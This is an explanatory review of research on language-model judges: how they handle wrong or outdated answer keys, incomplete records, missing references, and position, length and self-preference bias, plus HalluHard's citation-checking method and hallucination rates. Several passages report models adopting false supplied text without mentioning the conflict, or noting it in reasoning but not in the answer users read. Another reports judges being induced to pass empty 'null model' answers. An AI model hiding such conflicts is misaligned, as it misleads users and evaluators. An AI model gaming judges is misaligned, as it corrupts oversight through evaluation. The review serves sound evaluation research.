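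In a small comparison with human labels on 50 examples, *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o relied on its own knowledge when it graded against a correct answer. The paper argues that stronger models may be worse, because GPT-5.2 lost the most accuracy when a supplied text contradicted facts it was supposed to recall from memory. But that loss suggests the opposite, since a model that gives up what it knows for a supplied text is likely to follow a key too readily rather than override it.

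### Attempts to fix the problem with prompts

Lee and colleagues tried several prompts on GPT-4o, whose gap on SciQ with random swaps was 48.7 points. Telling the model that the key might differ from its own knowledge, and to grade only by the key, cut the gap to 34.1 points. This was the only change that narrowed the gap in all eight tests. Worked examples with swapped keys left the gap nearly unchanged at 49.2 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning widened it to 66.2, though it helped with plausible swaps and on PopQA.

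So getting a model to write out its reasoning is not the same as using one trained to reason. Lee and colleagues did not try the prompts on other judges, and an explicit instruction might work better on a newer one.

### Whether a judge should follow a wrong key

A judge that refuses to credit "Bing Russell" is right about *The Jungle Book*. Real keys contain errors too, so some resistance might seem welcome. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) gives evidence that a flawed key can do harm. Its annotators found 26 factually correct answers that the key-based labels marked incorrect. Judges with only the reference answers gave these an average score of about 0.3, while judges with retrieved facts gave them between 0.645 and 0.780.

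Those better judges had evidence, whereas the judges in the swapped-reference experiment had only their memory. Overriding the key also did not reliably lead to correct verdicts. A judge that graded by the facts would have passed the Shere Khan reply, but GPT-4o passed only 14.5% of such replies on SciQ. Memory can also be wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) had judges answer each question first and then use their own answer as a reference. This helped when the judge's answer was right, but when it was wrong, the judge penalized correct replies.

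A silent override also leaves the evaluator with only a failed reply and no way to tell whether the model, the key or the judge was at fault. It would be more useful for the judge to grade by the key and report any disagreement separately, so that a person could recheck the entry.

### Facts that changed after the judge's training

Overriding the key does clear harm when the key is newer than the judge's knowledge. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have answers that changed after the judge's training. Each updated reference would look plausible but false to the judge. On NQ-Open, GPT-4o passed 71.2% of replies that matched a plausible false key and failed the rest. At that rate, it would fail about 14 correct replies from a fully up-to-date model, and the evaluator would count them as hallucinations. A judge that passed the old answers would also reward models for being out of date.

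The answer key can also be the outdated one. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found a considerable share of outdated entries in five widely used factuality tests, and a newer judge that contradicts such an entry may be right. Whether the key or the judge is out of date, the reference conflicts with the judge's training, and an evaluator cannot tell from the reference alone which is older. Dating each entry helps only if the evaluator knows when the judge's knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that the cutoff dates developers state can differ from measured ones by months or years, and that one model can have several partial cutoffs.

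Evidence from law is somewhat reassuring. In *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a legal expert and a model judge scored the same 192 answers about statutes. They agreed most (kappa 0.82) on questions about amendments made after the training cutoff. Together with the small gaps on fast-changing facts, this suggests that the greater risk comes from facts that stayed the same for years and then changed. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar report in *When Facts Change* that models often behave inconsistently when a supplied text reflects a change since their cutoff.

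### Following supplied text too readily

Models that answer questions, rather than grade answers, tend to make the opposite error and follow the text they are given even when it is false. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) placed a false sentence before each question, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had given their own answer earlier in the conversation, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and the models adopted false answers less often for well-known facts than for obscure ones.

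The wording of the instruction mattered most. When the prompt told the five models in the study to use only the document, all of them followed it essentially every time. When the prompt told them to use their own knowledge, they followed the document between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagreed because their set-ups differed. In one, models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time when researchers had only replaced names in a passage. In another, models followed fluently written false passages about 96% of the time.

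Models seldom mention the conflict. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models false documents on professional questions they could answer correctly without help. The models usually adopted the document's answer, and only about a third of their responses pointed out the contradiction. Three of the five noted it more often in their reasoning than in the answer a user would read. In a second test, with realistic tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

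### Judges with an incomplete record

A model judge can make the same mistake when the supplied material is incomplete. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested judges on whether a cited document is still in force. It used RFCs, numbered technical documents from the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose index lists which RFC replaced which. For example, RFC 6342 replaced RFC 6312, which had appeared a month earlier under the same title. An answer that cites RFC 6312 today is out of date even if it quotes the text perfectly.

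For each of 48 cases in which a new document replaced an old one, Shah and colleagues wrote one answer that the judge should flag because it cites the old document. They matched it with correct answers that the judge should pass. One cites the new document, and another cites the old document as of a date when it was still current. A decoy cites a different old document, which a newer one updates but does not replace.

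The judge always received the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, without the sentences that state the replacement. In some runs it also received a line from a record of replacements. With a complete record, all four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations, but a simple lookup would have caught them too. Shah and colleagues then deleted half the record's entries, so its line for those documents wrongly read "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 affected citations each judge caught.

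| Judge | Documents only | Record reads "in force" | Record reads "no replacement recorded" | "In force", with a warning that the record is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Gemini received the same two documents each time, but with the extra line it missed 22 of the 23 cases it had caught without it. The four judges made no comment in most of their misses. The true wording "no replacement recorded" reduced catches almost as much as the false "in force". All four judges again caught fewer cases with a second random deletion, though the samples are too small to rank the judges.

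The warning restored most of the catches for three judges, but it also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 flagged eight of the 48 decoys from the documents alone, none with the damaged record, and eight again with the warning. It appears to have switched from one source to the other instead of weighing them. Shah and colleagues also gave the judges an explicit way to report a conflict between the record and the documents. Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 citations, and the other judges used it for three or fewer.

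These judges followed a bad record, while most judges in the swapped-reference experiment did not follow a bad answer key. The two results are compatible because the judges here are newer, and the record contradicted other documents in the prompt rather than a fact the judges had firmly learned.

### Right flags for wrong reasons

Shah and colleagues counted a catch only if the judge said it was objecting because the cited document had been replaced. In a pilot where Gemini saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 outdated answers but gave the right reason for only 11. Qwen 2.5 32B, an older open model, caught 42 of 48 outdated citations, but it also flagged 43 of the 48 answers that cited the same documents at a date when they were current. It was objecting to old documents whatever the date in the question.

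The newer judges passed nearly all of those dated answers, but they may have relied on a subtler shortcut, similar titles. Every decoy they flagged from the documents alone had nearly the same title as its newer neighbour. Gemma caught 29 of 33 replacements when the two titles were nearly identical, and 2 of 15 when they were not. Similar titles are a good clue among RFCs, where a replacement often repeats its predecessor's title and abstract. A judge that depends on them could easily miss a contract amendment that looks nothing like the original.

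## Judging correctness with no answer key

Evaluators often have no answer key, because the questions are new or because experts would need too long to write one. They can still ask a model judge whether a reply is correct, based on what the judge learned in training. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how well these verdicts match those of human experts, mostly on questions about business and finance.

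### Questions and labels from finance experts

Financial analysts wrote 80 conversations of two questions each, with a worked reference answer for every question. Writing and checking each one took about an hour. In one example, a firm leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023. It pays $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each lease year, and the question asks how the lease affects its accounts for 2023. Accounting rules let the firm spread the cost of such low-value items evenly, so the lease costs $21,000 / 2 = $10,500 a year, and the nine months in 2023 cost $7,875. The firm has paid only $3,000 of that, so it records the other $4,875 as an expense it still owes.

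Krumdick and colleagues added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a 2023 chatbot test. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people labelled each of the 1,200 replies. A reply with any wrong part counted as incorrect. Even experts found some replies hard to label. For example, one conversation in the *No Free Labels* dataset opens by asking how to compute the standard deviation of a two-stock portfolio. GPT-4o's reply to the follow-up question has one "Incorrect" label and two "Not sure" labels. The researchers left out the 14% of replies that had no clear verdict.

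Five of the six models then served as judges and marked each reply correct or incorrect. They did this under three conditions: with no reference, with their own answer to the question as the reference, and with a human-written reference.

### Judges and the questions they cannot answer

The table gives Cohen's kappa between each judge and the human labels, separately for questions the judge had itself answered correctly and questions it got wrong.

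| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own answer | Human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own answer | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

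Judges with no reference did little better than chance on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. A human-written reference raised kappa on these questions to between 0.56 and 0.81. The judge's own answer worked poorly as a reference because it was wrong. The gap between questions the judge had answered correctly and those it hadn't was wider when it had to choose between one correct and one incorrect reply. GPT-4o, using its own answer as the reference, scored 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.16 on the others.

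GPT-4o's kappa was 0.81 on questions it had failed and 0.59 on those it had answered correctly. Kappa depends on the mix of correct and incorrect replies, which differs between the two groups. On F1, another measure of accuracy, GPT-4o scored almost the same on both, at 0.84 and 0.86. The gap in kappa therefore does not mean that it grades hard questions better.

A weak judge with a good reference also beat a strong judge without one. Over all questions, Qwen-2.5-7B had a kappa of 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o had 0.47 with none. (An overall kappa can exceed the kappas of both groups, because it also credits the judge for passing more replies to easy questions than to hard ones.) Qwen is a much smaller model, and it answered only 46% of the finance questions correctly, against 68% for GPT-4o. But with the reference, a judge only has to check whether the reply reaches $7,875 by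 valid steps, and comparing two texts is easier than solving the lease problem. GPT-4o still did better when both judges had the reference, with a kappa of 0.68. When the judges chose between two replies, Qwen's lead with the reference over GPT-4o without it was much smaller, with F1 scores of 0.85 and 0.82.

A reference has to be correct, but a model can write it if a person checks it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges together scored 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had verified. They scored 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with deliberately wrong references, though GPT-4o did not always follow the wrong references, as in the swapped-reference experiment. Experts can therefore save time by checking a model's draft instead of writing an answer from scratch, but they still need to check it. Krumdick and colleagues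 found that 15 of the 40 GPT-4-written reference answers they used from MT-Bench were wrong or rested on invalid reasoning, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3.

The study's design probably makes the judges that had human references look more accurate than they are. The human labellers worked from the same references and were told to treat them as correct. If a reference was wrong, the judge and the labeller would make the same mistake, and the study would count that as agreement. But the analysts had checked the finance references repeatedly, so shared mistakes probably account for little of the effect.

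All the judges are also old models. A current model would answer more of these questions correctly, so fewer would fall in the right-hand half of the table. It would still have some questions there, and many if the questions were harder.

### How shared errors pass

A model that confuses paying for something with using it might answer the lease question with $3,000. A judge with no reference answer has to work out the figure itself. If it makes the same mistake, it also gets $3,000 and marks the reply correct.

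The table below shows how this affects an evaluation. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. The judge would also get 70 right, and it passes a reply only if the reply matches its own answer. In the first column, the two models' errors are independent and their wrong answers never coincide. In the second, they make exactly the same errors.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
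|---|---|---|
| Replies that match the judge's answer | 49 | 100 |
| Correct replies passed | 49 of 70 | 70 of 70 |
| Incorrect replies rejected | 30 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Right verdicts | 79 | 70 |

Agreement between the two models doubles, but the replies are no more accurate and the judge's verdicts are worse. An evaluator who saw only the judge's output would report a perfect score for a model that is wrong 30% of the time. Real pairs of models fall in between, and Ding's comparison of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggests the overlap can be large.

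The newest models are the hardest for model judges to grade, because they may be more accurate than any available judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of statistically correcting the judge's scores can cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half.

### Answer order and length

Some of a model judge's errors come from bias rather than gaps in its knowledge. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which did much to make model judges popular, documented that judges can favour a reply because of its position or length, or because they wrote it, as *FinTradeBench* (2026) recounts. The study also found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. However,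 the human raters chose the reply they preferred, which is not always the true one.

A judge comparing two replies may favour whichever comes first, so evaluators usually run each comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. Krumdick and colleagues counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed. This stops either reply from gaining by its position, but a changed verdict gives no evidence about which reply is right.

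Length is harder to control, since an evaluator cannot swap it between replies. A two-page explanation of why the lease costs $3,000 is as wrong as a one-line answer of $3,000, but it may look more thorough. Evaluators can tell the judge to ignore length or adjust the scores for it afterwards. Adjusting too much can penalize correct answers, which need to show their working for a question like this one. Judges can also be induced to pass answers with no real content, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites a study in which "null models" achieved high win rates on automatic benchmarks.

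### How much self-preference is real

A judge may often pick its own answers because they are better. Researchers therefore began to count only the cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than its rival's. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that this leaves another confound, because it selects questions that the judge answered badly. On such questions, the judge may be unsure which answer is better, whoever wrote them, and a judge that votes at random will pick its own worse answer half the time.

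Their correction is to replace the judge's worse answer with another model's worse answer to the same question. The rival answer stays the same. Since the judge wrote neither answer in the second comparison, it has no answer of its own to favour. Self-preference is then the difference:

self-preference = P(votes for its own worse answer) − P(votes for another model's worse answer)

Roytburg and colleagues applied this to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. The table gives some of their results. The middle column is calculated from the other two.

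| Judge and task | Votes for its own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, mathematics (MATH500) | 42.7% | 41.3% | 1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics (MATH500) | 30.6% | 35.7% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

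On average, the correction left only 10.4% of the self-preference that the older method measured. About half of the results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. The remaining self-preference was strongest in larger models. Asking judges to reason before voting, which earlier work had recommended, gave mixed results in these tests and seemed to increase self-preference in the Qwen models.

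The correction changes the explanation for these errors, but the judge still makes them. Qwen-2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers on MMLU a 62% chance of winning against a correct one. Using a judge from another company would remove the 19 points that come from authorship, but a judge no better than Qwen at answering the questions might well make the rest of the errors too. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar results. So most of the effect seems to come from how hard the question is for the judge, and little from who wrote the answer.

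Some of the estimates are rough. The GPT-4 row is based on 59 summaries, and for open-ended tasks such as summarization and translation, other models picked the worse answer. If those models made the same mistakes as the judge, the analysis would have missed those mistakes.

### References from a stronger model

If judges fail mainly because they don't know the answer, a stronger model might supply it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had 11 open models choose the better of two replies, and counted a verdict as right if it matched human annotators' choice. On average, the judges were right 72.3% of the time with a basic prompt and no reference, and 79.1% with a reference written by GPT-4o and detailed instructions on how to use it.

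Part of that 6.8-point gain came from the instructions. Judges using the researchers' own prompt without a reference scored 73.7%, so the reference and the guidance on using it added about 5.4 points. References helped much less under an older prompt that gave little guidance. With that prompt, judges scored 74.0% with GPT-4o's references and 73.3% with references they had written themselves.

GPT-4o's references also raised the average agreement between judges from 76.6% to 81.4%. Higher agreement alone would be weak evidence of better judging, because judges that share a wrong reference also agree more often. The judges did predict human choices more accurately, but those choices depend on how well a reply follows instructions as well as on whether it is true.

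Model judges make mistakes even when they have the correct answer. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges by giving them reference answers to reasoning problems and comparing their verdicts with human labels. GPT-4o judged 93% of ordinary replies correctly, but only 73% of a harder set of 1,000 replies on which leading models had disagreed. In the harder set, 709 replies were wrong, so a judge that rejected every reply would have scored 71%. A newer reasoning model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 96% on the ordinary replies and 88% on the harder ones.

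### Recent comparisons with human experts

Model judges can agree closely with people when someone has established the relevant facts beforehand. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 models for code that cannot work as requested, for example because it depends on a software package that nobody has published. A good reply points out the problem, and a hallucinated one invents the package's functions. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, was given a rubric and a short memo explaining why each request was impossible. It agreed with human labels on 94% of 138 replies, with a kappa of 0.91, and caught 42 of the 45 hallucinations.

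That kappa may be slightly too high. The labellers first worked without seeing the judge's verdicts, but then re-examined every reply where they disagreed with the judge. Any label they changed to match the judge raised the agreement, while shared errors went unnoticed. Most of the remaining disagreements involved requests that could be met, where a model used a real package but invented one of its functions. The memo for such a request confirms only that a solution exists, so the judge had to rely on its own knowledge of the package. The judge also tended to label empty replies as refusals, and Dasu and colleagues used a fixed rule for those instead.

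In finance, *Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (2025) reports kappas between 0.64 and 0.84 from three professionals' checks of four judges on samples from 21 tasks. For at least one of these tasks, reading company reports, the grading criteria require the judge to compare figures with a reference answer.

Other validations measure something weaker than agreement on facts. In *BizSage* (2026), GPT-4o scored 100 pieces of business research with a rubric. Its scores had a rank correlation above 0.75 with the average scores of five experts, and *BizSage* concludes that the judge is well calibrated. But a rank correlation only measures how closely the judge's ordering of the outputs matches the experts' ordering, so it would be just as high if the judge added 40 points to every score.

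Agreement is lower when the judge has to pick the reply people would prefer. In a pilot for *Fund2Persona* (2026), the judge and 15 human evaluators chose the same best market commentary 52.7% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. They chose the same piece of financial advice out of two 78.7% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Corrected for chance in the same way as kappa, agreement was about 0.41 for the commentary and 0.57 for the advice.

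### A judge against an official examination board

In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had three models take the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. Each model wrote a legal judgment. The exam's official jury graded all three judgments, and then GPT-4o graded them. GPT-4o's prompt contained the official criteria and the points available for each, but the paper doesn't mention giving it a reference judgment to compare them with.

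| Script (jury / GPT-4o) | Use of law, out of 30 | Analysis of facts, out of 30 | Language, out of 10 | Total, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 5 / 27 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 8 / 27 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 0 / 28 | 4 / 25 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark is 50, so the jury failed all three scripts and GPT-4o would have passed them all comfortably. The two agreed most on language, which a reader can assess from the page. They disagreed most on the law, because the scripts cited provisions that were irrelevant or did not exist, and a judge needs the statute, or a very good memory of it, to notice. Correlation can be high even when two judges give very different marks. The jury's totals and GPT-4o's have a Pearson correlation of 0.80 here, though three scripts are far too few to draw conclusions from.

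Three scripts and one older judge model are too little evidence for the claim in the paper's title. Karp and colleagues also did not test whether GPT-4o would have caught the bad citations if its prompt had included the statute.

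## A judge that looks up the cited sources

A judge with a search engine can check whether a cited source exists, which GPT-4o could not do in the Polish exam. The judge can also read the source to check whether it supports the claim, since a model can cite a real source for something it does not contain. HalluHard, a test from February 2026, checks both. It measures whether evidence supports a claim, and only indirectly whether the claim is true.

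### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer is rarely all right or all wrong, so evaluators split it into single claims. "Marie Curie was a Polish-born physicist who won two Nobel Prizes" contains at least three claims, about her birthplace, her profession and her prizes. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) popularized this approach with *FActScore*, which splits a model's biography of a person into short facts and checks each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports.

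*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) extended the check to the whole web with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. A language model splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, it writes a Google query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. According to *HalluLens*, the original version ran on GPT-3.5 and searched through Serper, a service that supplies Google results to programs.

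Wei, Yang and colleagues compared SAFE with crowd workers on about 16,000 facts, and the two gave the same label 72% of the time. The researchers then rechecked 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. If that sample is typical, SAFE was wrong on about 24% of the disagreements, or about 7% of all the facts. Its total error rate would be higher if SAFE and the crowd workers made the same mistake on other facts. The comparison was slightly uneven because the crowd workers had checked against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web.

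For well-documented topics, the choice of source may matter little. *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with a Wikipedia search to save money. Its counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively.

### Why search snippets mislead

Serper returns a short snippet from each page, not the full text. If the text that supports a true claim is deep in the page, or in a table or footnote, SAFE will reject the claim. It can also accept a false claim because an ambiguous snippet seems to confirm it.

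*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from particle physics. A model wrote that hypothetical particles called leptoquarks can contribute to a rare decay of B mesons, and cited a 2016 review. SAFE found only snippets describing a general review of leptoquarks, so it rejected the claim. HalluHard's judge opened the review, found the discussion of that decay and accepted the claim. Missing context of this kind explained half of the content verdicts that HalluHard's judge got right and SAFE got wrong. The other half came from differences in how closely each judge required a claim's wording to match the source.

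### Harder questions, with citations

Older tests had also become too easy. On LongFact, the question set that accompanies SAFE, the GPT-5 models' hallucination rate had fallen to around 1% even without web search. With search, GPT-5 answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, close to the limit for a test with errors in an estimated 3% of its entries.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, reviewed by experts in each field:

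- The 250 legal questions come mostly from an earlier study of legal research tools, with 50 more modelled on past California bar exams. One asks whether a court would admit testimony that a defendant had talked of leaving town the night before an assault.
- GPT-5-mini wrote the 250 research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, early enough for the models to have seen them in training. Half the papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30.
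- The 250 medical questions draw on clinical guidelines published before 2023, such as those of NICE, the body that issues guidance for the health service in England.
- The 200 coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular networking protocol.

After each answer, another model, playing the user, reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. Each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to support factual claims with citations in the text, so the judge has a specific source to look for.

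### From answer to verdict

For law, research and medicine, the judge works through each answer in six steps, using GPT-5-mini with reasoning switched on:

1. Claim extraction: the model picks out claims that come with a citation, and records each claim together with its source.
2. Search planning: it writes a search query for the claim and receives five results. If the evidence is insufficient, it refines the query and searches again, up to five times in all. SAFE always runs the same number of searches.
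3. Retrieval: in each round the judge typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF and extracts the full text.
4. Selection of passages: a program divides the text into blocks, and an embedding model, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning, finds those most relevant to the claim. The judge receives about 1,500 words at most.
5. Verdict: the judge decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as hallucinated.
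6. Fallback: if the passages do not settle the matter, a model that can run its own web searches takes over.

GPT-5-mini would be a poor judge if it relied on memory. When Fan and colleagues had it answer research questions with minimal reasoning and no search, 92.6% of its claims counted as hallucinated. As a judge, it only has to compare a claim with a text, as Qwen-2.5-7B did with the finance answers.

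### A real paper that does not support the claim

The project's website, *HalluHard*, illustrates the two checks with a short conversation about hallucination. When asked for a straightforward benchmark, the model recommends SimpleQA and cites "Wei et al., 2024". It describes SimpleQA's questions as challenging, diverse in topic and covering "time-sensitive knowledge".

The judge finds the paper and confirms the author and year, so the claim passes the reference check. But the paper rules out reference answers that change over time, which contradicts the last part of the description. The claim therefore fails the content check and counts as hallucinated, though looking up only the title would not have revealed the error.

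If the model had cited a paper that does not exist, the claim would have failed the reference check. For legal claims, the judge is instructed to fail the content check too when the source does not exist, because there is nothing to compare the claim with. It must also fail a legal citation with the wrong year, court or page number, even if it can tell which source the model meant.

The conversation also contains an ambiguous citation. In its next answer, the model recommends LongFact and again cites "Wei et al., 2024", but this is a different paper by a different Wei. The benchmark's name shows which paper is meant. Citations that gave only an author and year, with no such clue, caused most of the disagreements about references between the people who checked HalluHard's judge.

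The example also shows that the measured hallucination rate depends on how an evaluator splits an answer into claims. The model wrote three things about SimpleQA in one sentence, and two are accurate. If an evaluator splits the sentence into three claims, one in three is unsupported. HalluHard treats it as one claim, so the whole sentence fails. Its instructions for legal answers define an atomic item as one that cites a single source. Such an item can contain several statements, and every statement must have support. HalluHard's rates will therefore tend to be higher than those of a method that divides answers more finely.

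### The hallucination rate and the separate method for code

For the three domains with citations, the formula is:

hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / claims extracted and verifiable

A rate of 30% means that three in ten checked claims failed, because the denominator includes supported claims, whereas the AA-Omniscience rate excludes correct answers from its denominator. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions per domain and sampled five claims from each answer. With three answers per opening question, that gives at most 1,500 claims per model and domain.

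Checking code one claim at a time would produce false alarms. If a program defines its own function and then calls it, a web search for that function finds nothing. The judge therefore reads the whole response and looks for three kinds of invention:

| Kind | Example | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | A command to install version 9.4.1 of "pandas-pro" | The package does not exist |
| Import | A line importing "dataframe" from the library numpy | numpy has no such component |
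| Function call | Telling Python's json.loads to ignore comments | The function has no such option |

A coding response fails if it contains any invention, and the coding rate is the share of all responses that fail. The rate therefore depends on response length. If a model invents 3% of its function calls, independently of each other, a response with one call fails 3% of the time and a response with ten calls fails 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26% of the time. HalluHard's headline figure for each model averages this per-response rate with three per-claim rates, so it is useful for ranking models but has no simple interpretation.

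### How often the judge agrees with people

Two postgraduate students independently extracted and labelled the claims in ten answers to research questions. This took them about ten hours because they had to understand the papers before judging the claims. The table gives the agreement rates for the students and for three automatic judges, one of which was an OpenAI model with OpenAI's web search.

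| Comparison | Source exists as cited | Source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 and student 2 | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge and the students' consensus | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI judge with search and the consensus | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the consensus | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three judges were good at checking whether a source exists but worse at deciding whether it supports the claim. HalluHard's judge came closest to the students' judgments of support and cost about a third as much as the OpenAI judge.

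This is a small test, with ten answers and about 120 claims from a single domain. The 87.9% figure has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the order of the three judges could be due to chance. The claims may also have been easier than average, because those the students disagreed on may have been left out. The percentages fit, to within rounding, a comparison limited to about 100 claims on which the students agreed, with the three judges matching 87, 84 and 81 of 99 labels on support.

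Fan and colleagues report neither kappa nor the share of claims that the students rejected. HalluHard's judge found 74% of GPT-5.2's claims and 84% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims unsupported when the models answered research questions without search. If the students rejected a similar share of the claims in the ten answers, a judge that rejected every claim would have agreed with them about as often as SAFE did.

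In a second check, on law, one annotator reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% on references and 86% on support. The annotator confirmed or disputed the judge's verdicts instead of labelling claims from scratch, which may have raised the agreement. The judge wrongly rejected a citation to a real appeals court decision, *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, because its searches didn't confirm the volume and page. It also wrongly accepted a claim that a trademark ruling on the name "Fish-Fri" sets out a general rule about puns, although the ruling contains no such rule.

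Fan and colleagues report no comparison with human labels for medicine or code. Part of the coding test may not need a model judge, since a program can look up a package name in the official registry.

### Rates by model and domain

The models date from the second half of 2025. Rates are percentages of claims, except for code, where they are percentages of responses.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Code | Average |
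|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 36.8 | 58.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| GPT-5 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 | 71.8 |
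| DeepSeek Chat | 56.4 | 90.1 | 89.0 | 67.8 | 75.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 62.5 | 79.5 |
| Kimi K2, reasoning | 70.0 | 93.5 | 95.0 | 61.8 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 85.1 |

With search, only Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of about 30%, though Fan and colleagues give that figure for both models. Search helped most in research and medicine. It made no clear difference for GPT-5.2 in law or for Opus in code. In those two cases the rates were two or three percentage points higher with search, which could be chance.

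GPT-5's rate of 71.8% is far above the roughly 1% that its model family scored on LongFact. HalluHard covers more obscure topics and also uses a different standard. SAFE accepts a claim if search results support it, whereas HalluHard requires support from the source that the model cited. A correct claim attributed to the wrong source can therefore pass SAFE but fail HalluHard.

Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same company, but the effect of reasoning varied. In law, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, while Opus stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting. DeepSeek's reasoning version averaged 76.8% across the four domains, compared with 75.8% for its ordinary version. More reasoning led to longer answers with more sources, which gave the models more opportunities for error.

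The models had particular trouble with facts that are real but obscure. In a separate test of 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about little-known artworks and papers, and about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and guessed more often about the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that an obscure item leaves enough of a trace in a model's training to prompt a guess. The results for code fit this explanation, since every model but one hallucinated least in Python, the most widely used of the four languages.

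### What web search fixes

Search nearly eliminated citations that had the wrong details or pointed to sources that don't exist, but it reduced unsupported claims much less. The table covers research questions, and its last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Claims whose source is not as cited | Claims with a correctly cited source that does not support them | Failures among correctly cited claims |
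|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 49% |
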